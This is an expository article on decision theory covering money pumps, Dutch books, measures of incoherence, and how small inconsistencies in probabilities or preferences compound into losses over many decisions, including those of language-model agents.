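# Whether small incoherences add up to large losses over many decisions

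## Incoherence, exploitation and long runs of decisions

In decision theory, an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. An agent is coherent if a single utility function (a score for every outcome, higher for the outcomes it likes better) could produce all its preferences, and a single probability function could produce all its degrees of belief. Otherwise it is incoherent. In principle, someone who knows where the inconsistency lies can offer an incoherent agent a set of deals that it finds individually acceptable but that together lose it money whatever happens. This observation goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and philosophers have mostly used it to argue that rational agents must be coherent.

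Keeping a large body of beliefs fully coherent is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) concludes that any agent with limited computing power, human or machine, is coherent only up to some level. So most agents have some inconsistency that another party could exploit. How much that matters depends on how the losses add up over thousands of decisions.

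### A money pump and a Dutch book

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting goods with less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the standard example, in which an academic must choose between three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, since each step up in prestige costs only a little salary, but prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

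The academic starts with A. The dean offers to exchange A for C for $20, then C for B for another $20, and finally B for A for a third $20. The academic wants each swap and accepts it, and ends up with the original contract and $60 poorer. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first version of the example in 1955, and Gustafsson traces the term "money pump" to 1965.

A money pump can exploit a slight inconsistency. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in both cases prefers less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. These preferences form a cycle, though each may be worth only a fraction of a cent. An exploiter (whoever chooses the trades or bets to profit from the agent's inconsistency or error) can charge no more for a swap than the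 agent thinks it is worth. If that is less than the smallest coin, the exploiter can instead ask the agent to accept a small chance of having to pay a coin.

A Dutch book is the equivalent for probabilities, a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together lose it money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives an example with two bets. Exactly one of two events will happen, and the agent gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second a probability of 0.5. By the usual convention, an agent with probability *q* for an event will pay up to *q* dollars for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and will sell such a ticket for *q* dollars or more. So the agent buys the first ticket for 60 cents and the second for 50. It spends $1.10 and gets back $1 whichever event happens, so it loses 10 cents. If the two probabilities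 had added up to less than 1, the exploiter would have bought the tickets from the agent instead.

Real forecasters produce such numbers. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model from 2025, for the probability that a Democrat will win the 2028 US presidential election, and in a separate chat for the probability that a non-Democrat will win. It answered 50 percent and 55 percent. Buying both tickets at those prices costs $1.05 and pays back $1.

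### What the theorems prove and what they leave open

According to the Dutch Book theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, whenever an agent's betting prices violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

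For preferences the matter is less tidy, because an agent may see the pump coming. An academic who knows all the dean's offers in advance can stop partway. Gustafsson answers this by reordering the offers:

- The dean first asks for a small payment to let the academic keep A and end the matter.
- If the academic declines, the dean offers B.
- If the academic declines B as well, the remaining choice is between C and A.

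At the last step the academic would take C. The second step is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and the academic would take B. The first step is then a choice between B and A minus a payment. The academic prefers A even after the payment, and so pays, although declining all three offers would have kept A for free. If the preferences also stay the same when a penny is added to the options, Gustafsson can lengthen the sequence until the academic pays more than $1,000,000.

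None of this determines the size of the loss in an ordinary case. Filbry and colleagues treat a Dutch book as a yes-or-no test because multiplying all the stakes by a constant multiplies the loss by the same constant. The five-cent loss on the election tickets becomes $50 if each ticket pays $1,000. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, had already noted that the classical argument only separates coherent agents from incoherent ones, and proposed rates of loss and profit to measure how incoherent an agent is.

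Measuring the size of incoherence can give a very different picture from a yes-or-no test. Echenique, Lee and Shum's *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* examined two years of supermarket purchases by 494 households and found that 396 of them, about four in five, violated the consistency conditions that economists place on consumer choice. But the money that an exploiter could in theory have extracted came to around 6 percent of food spending, or about $12.80 on an average monthly bill of $213.

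The theorems also leave open how often an exploiter can repeat the trick. Gustafsson's dean is "only getting started" after the first $60. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, relates Frederic Schick's objection that the victim may notice the pattern after one round and refuse further trades. Someone also has to arrange the trades, and Levy quotes the philosopher David Lewis's remark that there "aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that one can decline to deal with them. The loss is "sure" only if the parties place and settle the bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same inconsistent prices would guarantee the agent a profit if the other party took the opposite side of each bet, although an exploiter would do that only by mistake.

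Lewis considered these side issues. In his view, the agent's real fault is holding two contradictory opinions about the value of one transaction, and the loss merely reveals the contradiction. A sure loss of one cent reveals it as well as a sure loss of a million dollars, which is probably why the classical literature contains so little analysis of the amounts.

### Four things that can be small or large

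Whether a small incoherence leads to a large loss depends on what counts as small and large. Take the election prices again, and suppose that an agent makes 10,000 decisions, during which an exploiter sells it a pair of $1 tickets 100 times, each time with the same five-cent excess. The number of decisions is called the horizon, written *n*, so here *n* = 10,000.

The *error in one decision* is the inconsistency itself, which here is two probabilities that add up to 1.05 instead of 1. It doesn't depend on the stake, which is the amount at risk in one bet or trade.

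The *total loss* over the horizon is 100 × $0.05 = $5. With tickets that pay $1,000 it would be $5,000.

The *loss rate* is the average loss per decision, which here is $5 divided by 10,000, or a twentieth of a cent. Most of the agent's decisions did not involve the exploiter, which lowers the average.

The *share of wealth* is the total loss divided by what the agent had at the start. A $5 loss is half the wealth of an agent that began with $10, and a twentieth of one percent for an agent that began with $10,000. This share can stay modest even when the exploiter picks the stakes. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) considered an agent whose present forecast differs from the forecast it expects to hold after seeing new data, and assumed that it cannot lose more than it owns. If the gap between the two forecasts is *D*, on a scale from 0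 to 1, an exploiter can take at most *D*/(1 + *D*) of the agent's wealth as a sure loss. For a gap of 0.05, that is just under 5 percent.

Exploitability differs from all of these because it concerns what could happen. It is the most an exploiter could take from the agent over a stated number of decisions at stated stakes. In the example, 10,000 decisions allow 5,000 pairs of tickets, so if every decision could be a purchase of this kind, the exploitability at $1 stakes would be $250. The agent actually lost $5. In arguments about the danger of incoherence, people often infer the actual loss from the exploitability, but the actual loss can be much smaller.

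### Incoherence and miscalibration

An agent can also lose money because its probabilities are wrong. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* defines a forecaster as well calibrated if, in the long run, events given a probability of 30 percent occur 30 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Miscalibration is a gap between the stated probabilities and those frequencies.

A forecaster might give rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.4 every day, in a place where it rains on half the days. The two probabilities add up to 1, so by the converse theorem nobody can make a Dutch book against this forecaster. But every morning, someone who knows the local weather can charge the forecaster 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The forecaster gains 40 cents on a wet day and loses 60 cents on a dry one, an average loss of 10 cents per ticket.

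That is the same 10 cents as in the first Dutch book, but a Dutch book requires only arithmetic and guarantees a profit on the first attempt. Profiting from the miscalibrated forecaster requires knowing more about rain than the forecaster does, and on any single day the exploiter is as likely to lose as to win. This difference in risk shrinks over a long run. If the days are independent, the exploiter has only about a 2 percent chance of being behind after 100 tickets.

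Gustafsson holds that losing to a better-informed party need not be a sign of irrationality, and the forecaster may have reasoned flawlessly from poor evidence. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated, so the forecaster cannot detect the problem through coherence alone.

A model can also be well calibrated but incoherent. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) imagine a language model that is right 70 percent of the time and reports 70 percent confidence in every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but it would give 70 percent to each of two answers that cannot both be true. An exploiter could sell it a ticket on each answer for a total of $1.40 and have to pay back at most $1. When Matta and colleagues tested an actual model, it was more confident of a two-step question than of the easier second step alone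 in 31 percent of cases. They measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed, so some of this incoherence may come from the measurement. Common changes to the models that reduced calibration error left such incoherence unchanged.

So the two faults can occur separately, and fixing one does not necessarily affect the other. It is not obvious which does more harm. When Reason and colleagues compared models that had to choose which data to collect, incoherence often changed the choice, but the harm from a changed choice depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were.

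### Why the horizon matters

Long runs of decisions now matter in practice because of AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task through many steps. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* describes agents for complex tasks that take days or weeks; at one step a minute, a week holds about 10,000 steps. These steps also depend on one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says that each decision carries its state and consequences forward, and *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) says that early errors distort later choices and gradually steer an agent away from its objective. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a textbook model in which independent errors make the chance of success fall exponentially with the number of steps, then cites evidence that errors in real runs cluster, which the model does not allow for. Long runs may also bring out more inconsistency.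 Filbry and colleagues found that for almost every combination of model and probability rule they tried, more than half of the judgments collected in separate chats were open to a Dutch book, while the share was markedly lower within a single chat. An agent that spreads its work over many sessions without a good record of its earlier judgments is presumably closer to the case of separate chats.

There are four broad possibilities for how the total loss *L*(*n*) grows with the horizon *n*. The table gives an illustrative formula for each, all starting with a loss of five cents on the first decision.

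| Growth of the total loss | Example of *L*(*n*), in dollars | After 100 decisions | After 10,000 decisions | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to *n* | 0.05 × *n* | $5 | $500 | Constant |
| Faster | 0.05 × *n*² | $500 | $5,000,000 | Rises |
| Slower | 0.05 × √*n* | $0.50 | $5 | Falls towards zero |
| Up to a ceiling | 0.05 × *n*, but never above 2 | $2 | $2 | Falls towards zero once *L*(*n*) reaches the ceiling |

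Each row has a plausible mechanism. Losses should grow in proportion to the number of decisions if an exploiter can keep repeating the same trades with an agent that never changes. They could grow faster if one bad decision makes the next one worse or raises the stakes, and slower if the agent learns from its losses. They reach a ceiling when the agent runs out of money or the exploiter runs out of profitable trades. Two agents with identical preferences can therefore belong in different rows if one meets an exploiter at every decision and the other rarely does.

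## How large a single incoherence is

Each row of that table starts from a loss of five cents on the first decision. Such a loss grows with the size of the bets, so it measures an agent's incoherence only when divided by that size. There is more than one way to do this, and the choice can change which of two agents ranks as more incoherent.

### Dividing the loss by the money at risk

*Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) treats a bet as an investment by both parties. Each party puts the most it can lose into escrow, where a third party holds the money until the outcome is clear. If the agent pays 55 cents for a ticket with a $1 prize, its escrow is 55 cents and the exploiter's is the remaining 45 cents. The *rate of loss* is the agent's sure loss divided by its own escrow, and the *rate of profit* is the same loss divided by the exploiter's escrow. Doubling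 every bet doubles both the loss and the escrows, so neither rate changes.

The agent puts up $1.05 for the election tickets, priced at 50 and 55 cents, and the exploiter puts up 95 cents. The agent is sure to lose five cents, which is a rate of loss of 4.8 percent on the agent's stake and a rate of profit of 5.3 percent on the exploiter's.

The exploiter chooses the bets that maximize the rate, which sometimes means leaving one out. Schervish and colleagues gave an example in 1999 with three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. One agent prices the $1 tickets at 60, 70 and 20 cents, and another prices all three at 50 cents. Either agent would pay $1.50 for a full set that returns $1, so both have a rate of loss of one third. The exploiter's escrow for a full set is also $1.50, so selling one to either agent gives a rate of profit of one third. But against the agent with unequal prices,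 the exploiter can do better by selling only the 60-cent and 70-cent tickets. That earns at least 30 cents on an escrow of 70 cents, a rate of 43 percent, so the two agents differ in their rate of profit even though their rate of loss is the same.

A set of bets has several escrows, and *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) singles out two ways to combine them from the family that Schervish and colleagues proposed: add them up, or use only the largest. The two methods can rank agents' incoherence in opposite orders. Suppose Ann will pay 55 cents for each of two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1. Ben will pay 54 cents for each ticket in ten such pairs, each pair on an unrelated question.

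Ann loses 10 cents on a total escrow of $1.10, or 9.1 percent, and Ben loses 80 cents on a total of $10.80, or 7.4 percent, so Ann is more incoherent by this measure. Dividing each loss by the largest single escrow instead, which is 55 cents for Ann and 54 cents for Ben, gives 18 percent for Ann and 148 percent for Ben. Dividing by the total works like taking an average, so repeating a mistake on ten questions does not raise the result, but it does when the divisor is the largest escrow.

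### Distance from coherence

Another way to measure incoherence is by how far the agent's probabilities would have to move to become coherent. In the election case, lowering 0.55 to 0.50 is enough. That change of 0.05 equals the sure loss on a pair of $1 tickets. This equality reflects a general result by De Bona and Finger (2015), who showed in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* that Dutch-book measures and distance measures coincide if the limit on the bets matches the way of measuring distance.

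The limits here apply to the stake, which in this literature is the sum of the two escrows, or $1 for a $1 ticket. Write *q*₁, …, *q*ₘ for the agent's probabilities and *p*₁, …, *p*ₘ for a coherent set. If the exploiter can stake at most $1 on each bet, then

largest sure loss = the smallest value of |*q*₁ − *p*₁| + … + |*q*ₘ − *p*ₘ| over all coherent *p*.

This sum of changes is called the Manhattan distance. If the exploiter can instead stake at most $1 across all the bets, the largest sure loss equals the largest single change |*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|, where *p* is the coherent set of forecasts that makes that change smallest. For the election forecasts, this change is 0.025, because lowering both by 0.025 makes them add up to 1.

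Half of the result is easy to prove. At coherent prices, every set of bets has at least one outcome in which the exploiter makes no profit. Moving a price from *p*ᵢ to *q*ᵢ changes the gain on a $1 ticket by |*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|. The guaranteed gain at the agent's prices therefore cannot exceed the sum of these differences.

The other half is that the exploiter can always earn the full distance. This follows from a minimax theorem in game theory. The theorem implies that the exploiter does equally well whether it commits to its bets before or after an opponent picks the coherent probabilities that govern the outcome. An exploiter that bets afterwards can stake $1 on the profitable side of every mispriced event, and expects to earn |*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ| from each. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* gives a short proof of this kind for the case where the total stake is limited. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable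 Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, derives the case where each bet is limited from a more general theorem.

Staffel has argued for limiting the stake of each bet. One reason, among those De Bona and Staffel summarise, is that escrows give odd results for claims that are certainly true or certainly false. An agent that gives a contradiction a probability of 0.1 will pay ten cents for a $1 ticket that can never pay out, and so loses its whole escrow. An agent that gives the contradiction 0.9 loses its whole escrow too, so both have a rate of loss of 100 percent, although 0.9 is the worse mistake. Dividing the loss by the stake instead gives 10 percent and 90 percent.

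The other reason is that with a limit on the total stake, the score depends only on the agent's worst mistake, because the exploiter would put the whole dollar there. An agent that gives a logical truth a probability of zero would get the worst possible score, whatever its other probabilities were.

Limiting each bet also seems more natural for long runs of decisions, since each decision usually has its own stake. But decisions can be bad even when the possible sure loss is small, and cyclic preferences need a separate measure based on the loss per trade.

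### Many small errors at once

The choice of limit matters most when an agent holds many related probabilities. Suppose 100 equally good runners enter a race that exactly one of them will win. Each has a 0.01 probability of winning, but the agent assigns each 0.012. The exploiter sells the agent a $1 ticket on each runner for 1.2 cents. The agent pays $1.20 and gets back $1, so it loses 20 cents in a single round from errors of only 0.002 per runner.

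| Agent | Largest sure loss with at most $1 on each bet | Largest sure loss with at most $1 on all bets together |
|---|---|---|
| Election forecasts | $0.05 | $0.025 |
| Ann, one faulty pair | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Ben, ten faulty pairs | $0.80 | $0.04 |
| 100 runners | $0.20 | $0.002 |

The race is the mildest case in the table when the total stake is limited, but only Ben does worse than the race when the limit is on each bet.

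Calling the errors in this example small is a little unfair. An error of 0.002 is tiny compared with 1, but it is a fifth of the correct probability. Spreading the probability over more outcomes makes each error smaller in absolute terms, but an agent that overprices every outcome by a fifth still pays $1.20 for a sure dollar.

The errors are also all in the same direction. If the agent gave half the runners 0.012 and the other half 0.008, the probabilities would add up to 1 and nobody could make a Dutch book on the race. If each error were independently 0.002 up or down at random, most of the errors would cancel. The sum of independent errors typically grows with the square root of their number, so the total would typically miss 1 by about 0.02, and the sure loss would be about two cents instead of 20.

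Errors in real systems don't always cancel. Kato cites an audit of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When the auditors asked about three mutually exclusive labels one at a time, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. Without a shared upward bias, the average would have been at most about 1.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against language models' forecasts of events in stock-return data. This profit was higher when the events had richer logical relationships, and irrelevant details in the context could raise it tenfold. They limit the total stake, so adding up more errors of the same size can't by itself explain the effect of richer relationships. The extra relationships probably expose larger contradictions.

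Errors can also add up along a chain of reasoning. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* gives a bound for a derivation of *n* steps, each relying on up to *m* extra premises. If the agent doubts each premise by at most *ε*, and its probabilities break the rule for each step by at most *δ*, then its doubt about the conclusion can exceed its doubt about the starting point by at most *n*(*mε* + *δ*). This bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. With one extra premise per step and both *ε* and *δ* at 0.002, the conclusion of a fifty-step derivation can be up to 0.20 less probable than the starting point. Half of that 0.20 is legitimate doubt about the premises, and the other half is incoherence.

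### Whether updating makes incoherence worse

So far the agent's probabilities have stayed fixed. When a coherent agent learns that *E* is true, it conditionalizes. Its new probability for *A* is its old probability for *A* and *E* together, divided by its old probability for *E*. If *E* was unlikely, the agent divides by a small number, which magnifies any error in the numerator.

An agent might give a probability of 0.01 to a fire alarm going off tonight, 0.007 to an alarm with a fire, and 0.005 to an alarm without one. The last two should add up to 0.01 but total 0.012, so an exploiter trading $1 tickets with the agent can take 0.2 cents for certain. If the alarm goes off, the agent divides both numbers by 0.01 and now gives 0.7 to a fire and 0.5 to no fire. An exploiter can then sell it a $1 ticket on each outcome for $1.20 in total and pay back $1, so the possible sure loss has grown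 from 0.2 cents to 20 cents.

The growth factor is one divided by the probability of the evidence, here 100. The factor is often large for agents that have learned a lot, because the exact combination of things they learned was very unlikely beforehand. For example, ten independent pieces of evidence, each with probability one half, give a factor of 1,024.

Measured in advance, the damage is smaller, because the alarm will probably stay silent. De Bona and Staffel measure it that way, by counting the agent's plans for updating as part of its present state. They start with a coherent agent that gives 0.8 to *B*, 0.4 to *A* and *B* together, and 0.4 to *B* without *A*. It should move to 0.5 for *A* if it learns *B*, but plans to move to 0.4. An exploiter who knows the plan proceeds as follows:

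- Before the agent learns anything, the exploiter sells it a ticket worth $1 if *A* and *B* are both true, for 40 cents.
- The exploiter also sells it a ticket worth 40 cents if *B* is false, for 8 cents.
- If the agent learns *B*, the exploiter buys from it a ticket worth $1 if *A* is true, for 40 cents.

Whether *B* is true or false, the agent has paid 48 cents and gets back 40, so it loses 8 cents. If *B* is true, the two tickets involving *A* cancel out. This loss equals the error in the agent's plan, 0.1, multiplied by the probability that the plan will be used, 0.8. Philosophers call this series of bets a Dutch strategy, and it works only if the exploiter knows in advance how the agent will update.

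Standard conditionalization is only defined for coherent probabilities, so an incoherent agent cannot use it. De Bona and Staffel propose a broader rule, *tolerant conditionalization*, which requires that the agent's plans not increase the sure loss it is already exposed to. They show that following this rule amounts to finding a coherent set of probabilities as close as possible to the agent's own, by the Manhattan distance, and conditionalizing those probabilities instead.

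In one example, two agents, Jane and Clara, both assign probabilities of 0.4 to *A* and *B* together, 0.4 to *B* without *A*, 0.9 to *B* and 0.1 to its negation. An exploiter can already take a guaranteed 10 cents from either of them, because the first two probabilities add up to 0.8 when they should add up to the 0.9 given to *B*. Jane plans to give *A* a probability of 0.5 if she learns *B*, which leaves her sure loss at 10 cents, but Clara plans to give it 0.3, which raises her sure loss to 23 cents. Any planned probability between 4/9 and 5/9 would have left the loss unchanged.

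In the alarm example, the rule lets the agent give a fire any probability from 0.5 to 0.7, as long as the remainder goes to there being no fire. The careless agent broke the rule by planning on 0.7 for a fire and 0.5 for no fire. A simple repair is to divide by 0.012, the sum of the two parts, instead of by 0.01. That gives about 0.58 and 0.42, which is within the permitted range. In 1999, Schervish and colleagues found something similar for three outcomes whose prices add up to less than 1. In their case, an incoherent agent that sets its conditional price by this kind of division never raises the exploiter's rate of profit.

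So updating does not have to make incoherence worse, and an agent that follows De Bona and Staffel's rule ends up with coherent probabilities. But they don't offer the rule as a procedure for real thinkers, and finding the nearest coherent probabilities can be very hard when there are many beliefs. Measuring the loss in advance also makes rare failures look harmless. The careless plan for the alarm raises the possible sure loss only from 0.2 to 0.4 cents, because the alarm is so unlikely. On the night it goes off, though, the agent can lose 20 cents on a single pair of tickets.

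Common machine-learning models do not update coherently either. Reason and colleagues calculated the average shift in a model's forecast under its own predictions of new data. This shift should be zero. They divided its square by the square of the forecasts' spread around their average as the new data vary. The ratio was indistinguishable from zero for exact Bayesian methods. On regression tasks, its median was 0.47 for nearest-neighbour prediction and 0.90 for CatBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, so CatBoost's unjustified shift was almost as large as the spread. These figures describe a single update. Reason and colleagues suggest that the effects may compound when a model plans through a sequence of actions and updates, but they did not test this.

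## Repeated money pumps: why the loss grows in proportion to the trades

The natural measure of incoherence in preferences is how much an exploiter can collect per trade. Gustafsson's dean collected $20 on each of three swaps, but most agents would pay more for some swaps than for others, and would make some only if they were paid.

Write *w*(*x*, *y*) for the most an agent will pay to swap *x* for *y*. If the agent wants compensation for the swap, *w*(*x*, *y*) is negative. A coherent agent that values every dollar equally has a utility function *u*, measured in money, and pays up to the difference *u*(*y*) − *u*(*x*). An approximately coherent agent may go over that by a small amount *ε*, so that for every pair of items

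*w*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *u*(*y*) − *u*(*x*) + *ε*.

### A limit on the total loss

Suppose the agent starts with item *x*₀ and makes *n* trades, passing through *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on up to *x*ₙ. Adding up the inequality for all the trades gives

total paid ≤ [*u*(*x*₁) − *u*(*x*₀)] + [*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + [*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)] + *nε*.

Every utility in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the two ends remain:

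total paid ≤ *u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*₀) + *nε*.

A money pump returns the agent to the item it started with, so the values of the first and last items also cancel, and the agent loses at most *nε*. If the agent finishes with a different item, it may have paid more than *nε*, but the extra is at most the improvement in *u*. That improvement can't exceed the gap in *u* between the best and worst items, however many trades the agent makes.

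An agent with an *ε* of one cent therefore can't lose more than $100 over 10,000 trades. With fixed preferences, losses from a money pump never grow faster than the number of trades. Gustafsson mentions Burros's 1974 complaint that money pumps need only cause negligible losses. Over *n* trades, that is true whenever *nε* is negligible.

### Why an exploiter can reach the limit

Losses can come close to this limit when there are finitely many items. In that case, the smallest *ε* for which some utility function satisfies the inequality equals the largest average payment per trade around any cycle of swaps. Call that average *λ*.

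If the best cycle has *k* trades, the agent pays *kλ* for one trip around it. The limit allows it to pay at most *kε*, so *ε* can't be smaller than *λ*.

To show that *ε* need not be larger, subtract *λ* from every payment. After that, no cycle has a positive total. Now choose any item *s* as a starting point, and let *u*(*x*) be the largest total of these reduced payments along any route from *s* to *x*. A largest total exists because going around a cycle on the way never adds anything, which leaves only the finitely many routes that visit no item twice. One way to reach *y* is to take the best route to *x* and then swap *x* for *y*, so

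*u*(*y*) ≥ *u*(*x*) + *w*(*x*, *y*) − *λ*.

Rearranging this gives the original inequality with *ε* = *λ*. Dasdan (2026) states the equivalent fact for the smallest average, using shortest routes instead of longest ones, in *Bounds on Longest Simple Cycles in Weighted Directed Graphs*.

An exploiter who keeps repeating the best cycle therefore collects exactly *λ* per trade, so the loss grows in proportion to the number of trades. If *λ* is zero or negative, there is no pump. For example, an agent that demands a cent for every swap, however good the swap is, has a *λ* of minus one cent, and nobody can profit by trading with it around a cycle.

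### A three-item example

Suppose an agent collects postcards and will swap three of them, A, B and C, on the following terms. The entries are in cents, and a negative entry is the amount the agent wants to be paid for the swap.

| Agent gives up | To get A | To get B | To get C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 2 |
| B | −6 | – | 4 |
| C | −3 | −5 | – |

This agent prefers C to B, B to A, and C to A, so its preferences contain no cycle, but the amounts it will trade for are inconsistent. It will pay 5 cents to go from A to B and another 4 to go from B to C, but it will accept as little as 3 cents to go back from C to A. An exploiter earns 5 + 4 − 3 = 6 cents per round, or 2 cents per trade. The exploiter would lose money on every other cycle. Swapping any two cards back and forth loses a cent, and going around in the opposite direction loses 9. So *λ* is 2 cents.

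The construction in the proof, starting from A, gives *u*(A) = 0, *u*(B) = 3 and *u*(C) = 5. The agent overpays by exactly 2 cents relative to these values on each swap in the profitable cycle. After 9,999 trades, or 3,333 rounds, it holds card A again and has lost $199.98, which is exactly *nε*.

With three cards it is easy to check every cycle, but the number of cycles grows very quickly. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, calculates that 25 observed purchases have more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone. Karp (1978) found a method that avoids listing them. Karp's version finds the smallest average, and *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) gives the version for the largest. With *m* items, let *D*ₖ(*x*) be the most an exploiter can collect in exactly *k* trades that start from a fixed item and end at *x*. Then

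*λ* = the largest value over all *x* of { the smallest value over *k* < *m* of [*D*ₘ(*x*) − *D*ₖ(*x*)] / (*m* − *k*) }.

For the postcards, starting from A, these are the values of *D* in cents:

| Number of trades | Ending at A | Ending at B | Ending at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | – | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

For card A, the formula compares (6 − 0)/3 = 2 with (6 + 1)/1 = 7 and keeps the 2. The same calculation gives −0.5 for B and −8 for C. The largest of the three is 2 cents, as expected.

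The work grows with the number of items times the number of possible swaps, so 1,000 items would take roughly a billion elementary steps, which is little for a computer. Karp's short recipe for reading off the cycle itself contained a mistake. *Computable Ergodic Optimisation* (2026) reports that the mistake went unnoticed for four decades and that Chaturvedi and McConnell corrected it in *A note on finding minimum mean cycle* (2017). The mistake does not affect the formula for *λ*.

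Repetition makes the exploiter's problem easier. An exploiter who can go around a cycle only once, visiting no item twice, wants the cycle with the largest total, which Dasdan notes is NP-hard to find. An exploiter who can keep going wants the largest average per trade, which Karp's method finds quickly. Long cycles also matter less than they might seem to, because a total of 6 cents from a cycle through 100 items is only 0.06 cents per trade.

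### Money pumps in a stream of purchases

An exploiter would not have a table of *w*. Economists usually have a record of prices and purchases, and Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, study how much money someone could extract from a consumer with such a record.

In their simplest example, a consumer buys one unit of one good and two of another when the prices are $1 and $2. Later the prices are $2 and $1, and the consumer buys two units and one. Each purchase costs $5, because the consumer always buys more of the dearer good. A supplier who knows this sells the consumer both bundles for $10 in total, but buys each bundle when the other one is on sale to the consumer. Each then costs the supplier only $4. The supplier ends with no change in stock and a profit of $2. (It has to borrow some stock in the meantime.)

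Lanier and colleagues define the total money pump as the most a supplier could earn by reordering the purchases in this way, and prove that it equals the least utility the consumer could have wasted. For a given utility function, the waste in each period is how far the consumer's utility minus spending falls short of the best achievable at that period's prices. The least waste is the total across all periods under the utility function that makes this total smallest. In the example, one such function gives the two bundles equal utility, so the consumer wastes $1 in each period by buying the more expensive one.

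The first half of the proof uses the same cancellation as before. In each period, the consumer could have bought the bundle that the supplier bought. Over the whole record, the supplier buys the same bundles as the consumer in a different order, so the utilities cancel and only the difference in cost remains. The waste is therefore at least as large as the pump under any utility function. For the second half, Lanier and colleagues show that the supplier's best buying plan contains no money pump. Some utility function therefore fits the plan perfectly, and under that function the consumer wastes no more than the supplier earns.

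They then let the number of recorded periods grow, assuming that prices and purchases follow the same statistical pattern throughout, that periods far apart are almost independent, and that the variance is finite. Under these conditions, the total money pump divided by the number of periods converges with probability one to a constant. If that constant is positive, the total grows in proportion to time.

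The exploiter can earn that constant knowing only how often each set of prices occurs and how often the consumer buys each bundle, without knowing which bundles the consumer buys at which prices or what will happen next. In the long run, perfect foresight would not increase the profit per period.

Suppose a coin toss decides each day which of the two price lists applies, and the consumer keeps buying more of whichever good is more expensive. The supplier buys the cheaper bundle every day and earns $1 a day, or $10,000 over 10,000 days. Because heads and tails won't come up equally often, the supplier will typically end up about 100 units short of one good and 100 over on the other, which costs about $100 to correct even at the worse prices. A supplier who could foresee every toss would avoid that cost and earn about one percent more.

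An exploiter who has to wait for prices to recur can earn less per trade than one who chooses the trades. Kader considers a record of three purchases costing $11, $9 and $15. A cycle through all three yields $7, or about $2.33 per purchase, and no other reordering of the full record yields more. A cycle through just the $11 and $9 purchases yields $5, or $2.50 per purchase. An exploiter who could recreate those two situations at will would skip the $15 purchase, but one who supplies the consumer in every period can't skip it.

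Lanier and colleagues count some behavior as a money pump that is not incoherent in the ordinary sense. A household might buy one bottle of olive oil at $10 when money is tight, and two bottles at $12 each after a pay rise. It could have saved $2 by buying two bottles at the lower price and one later. Yet a single utility function can explain both purchases, because the household had more to spend the second time. The theorem treats a dollar as equally valuable in every period, so it can overstate the incoherence of people whose income changes.

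### When payments are a share of wealth

The postcard collector pays the same number of cents per trade however poor it becomes. Another agent might pay a fixed share of its wealth instead. If the share is 0.01 percent, each trade leaves it with 0.9999 of what it had, so after 10,000 trades it has 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 percent, of its original wealth. The table compares this agent with one that pays a flat $1 per trade, when both start with $10,000.

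| Number of trades | Total paid at $1 per trade | Total paid at 0.01 percent of wealth per trade |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | $99.51 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $952 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $6,321 |
| 50,000 | $10,000 (the money has run out) | $9,933 |

The two totals are almost the same at first. Later the proportional payments shrink along with the agent's wealth, so the agent never quite goes broke.

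A money pump exposes an agent to unbounded losses in the sense that *nε* exceeds any given sum of money after enough trades. But an agent can't pay money that it doesn't have and can't borrow, so neither agent in the table can lose more than $10,000.

With proportional payments, the logarithm of wealth falls by about 0.0001 per trade, without limit. The *nε* theorem still holds if one measures each payment by how much it lowers this logarithm. Economists often assume that an agent's utility is the logarithm of its money. Such an agent loses the same amount of utility on every trade, so its total loss of utility has no limit.

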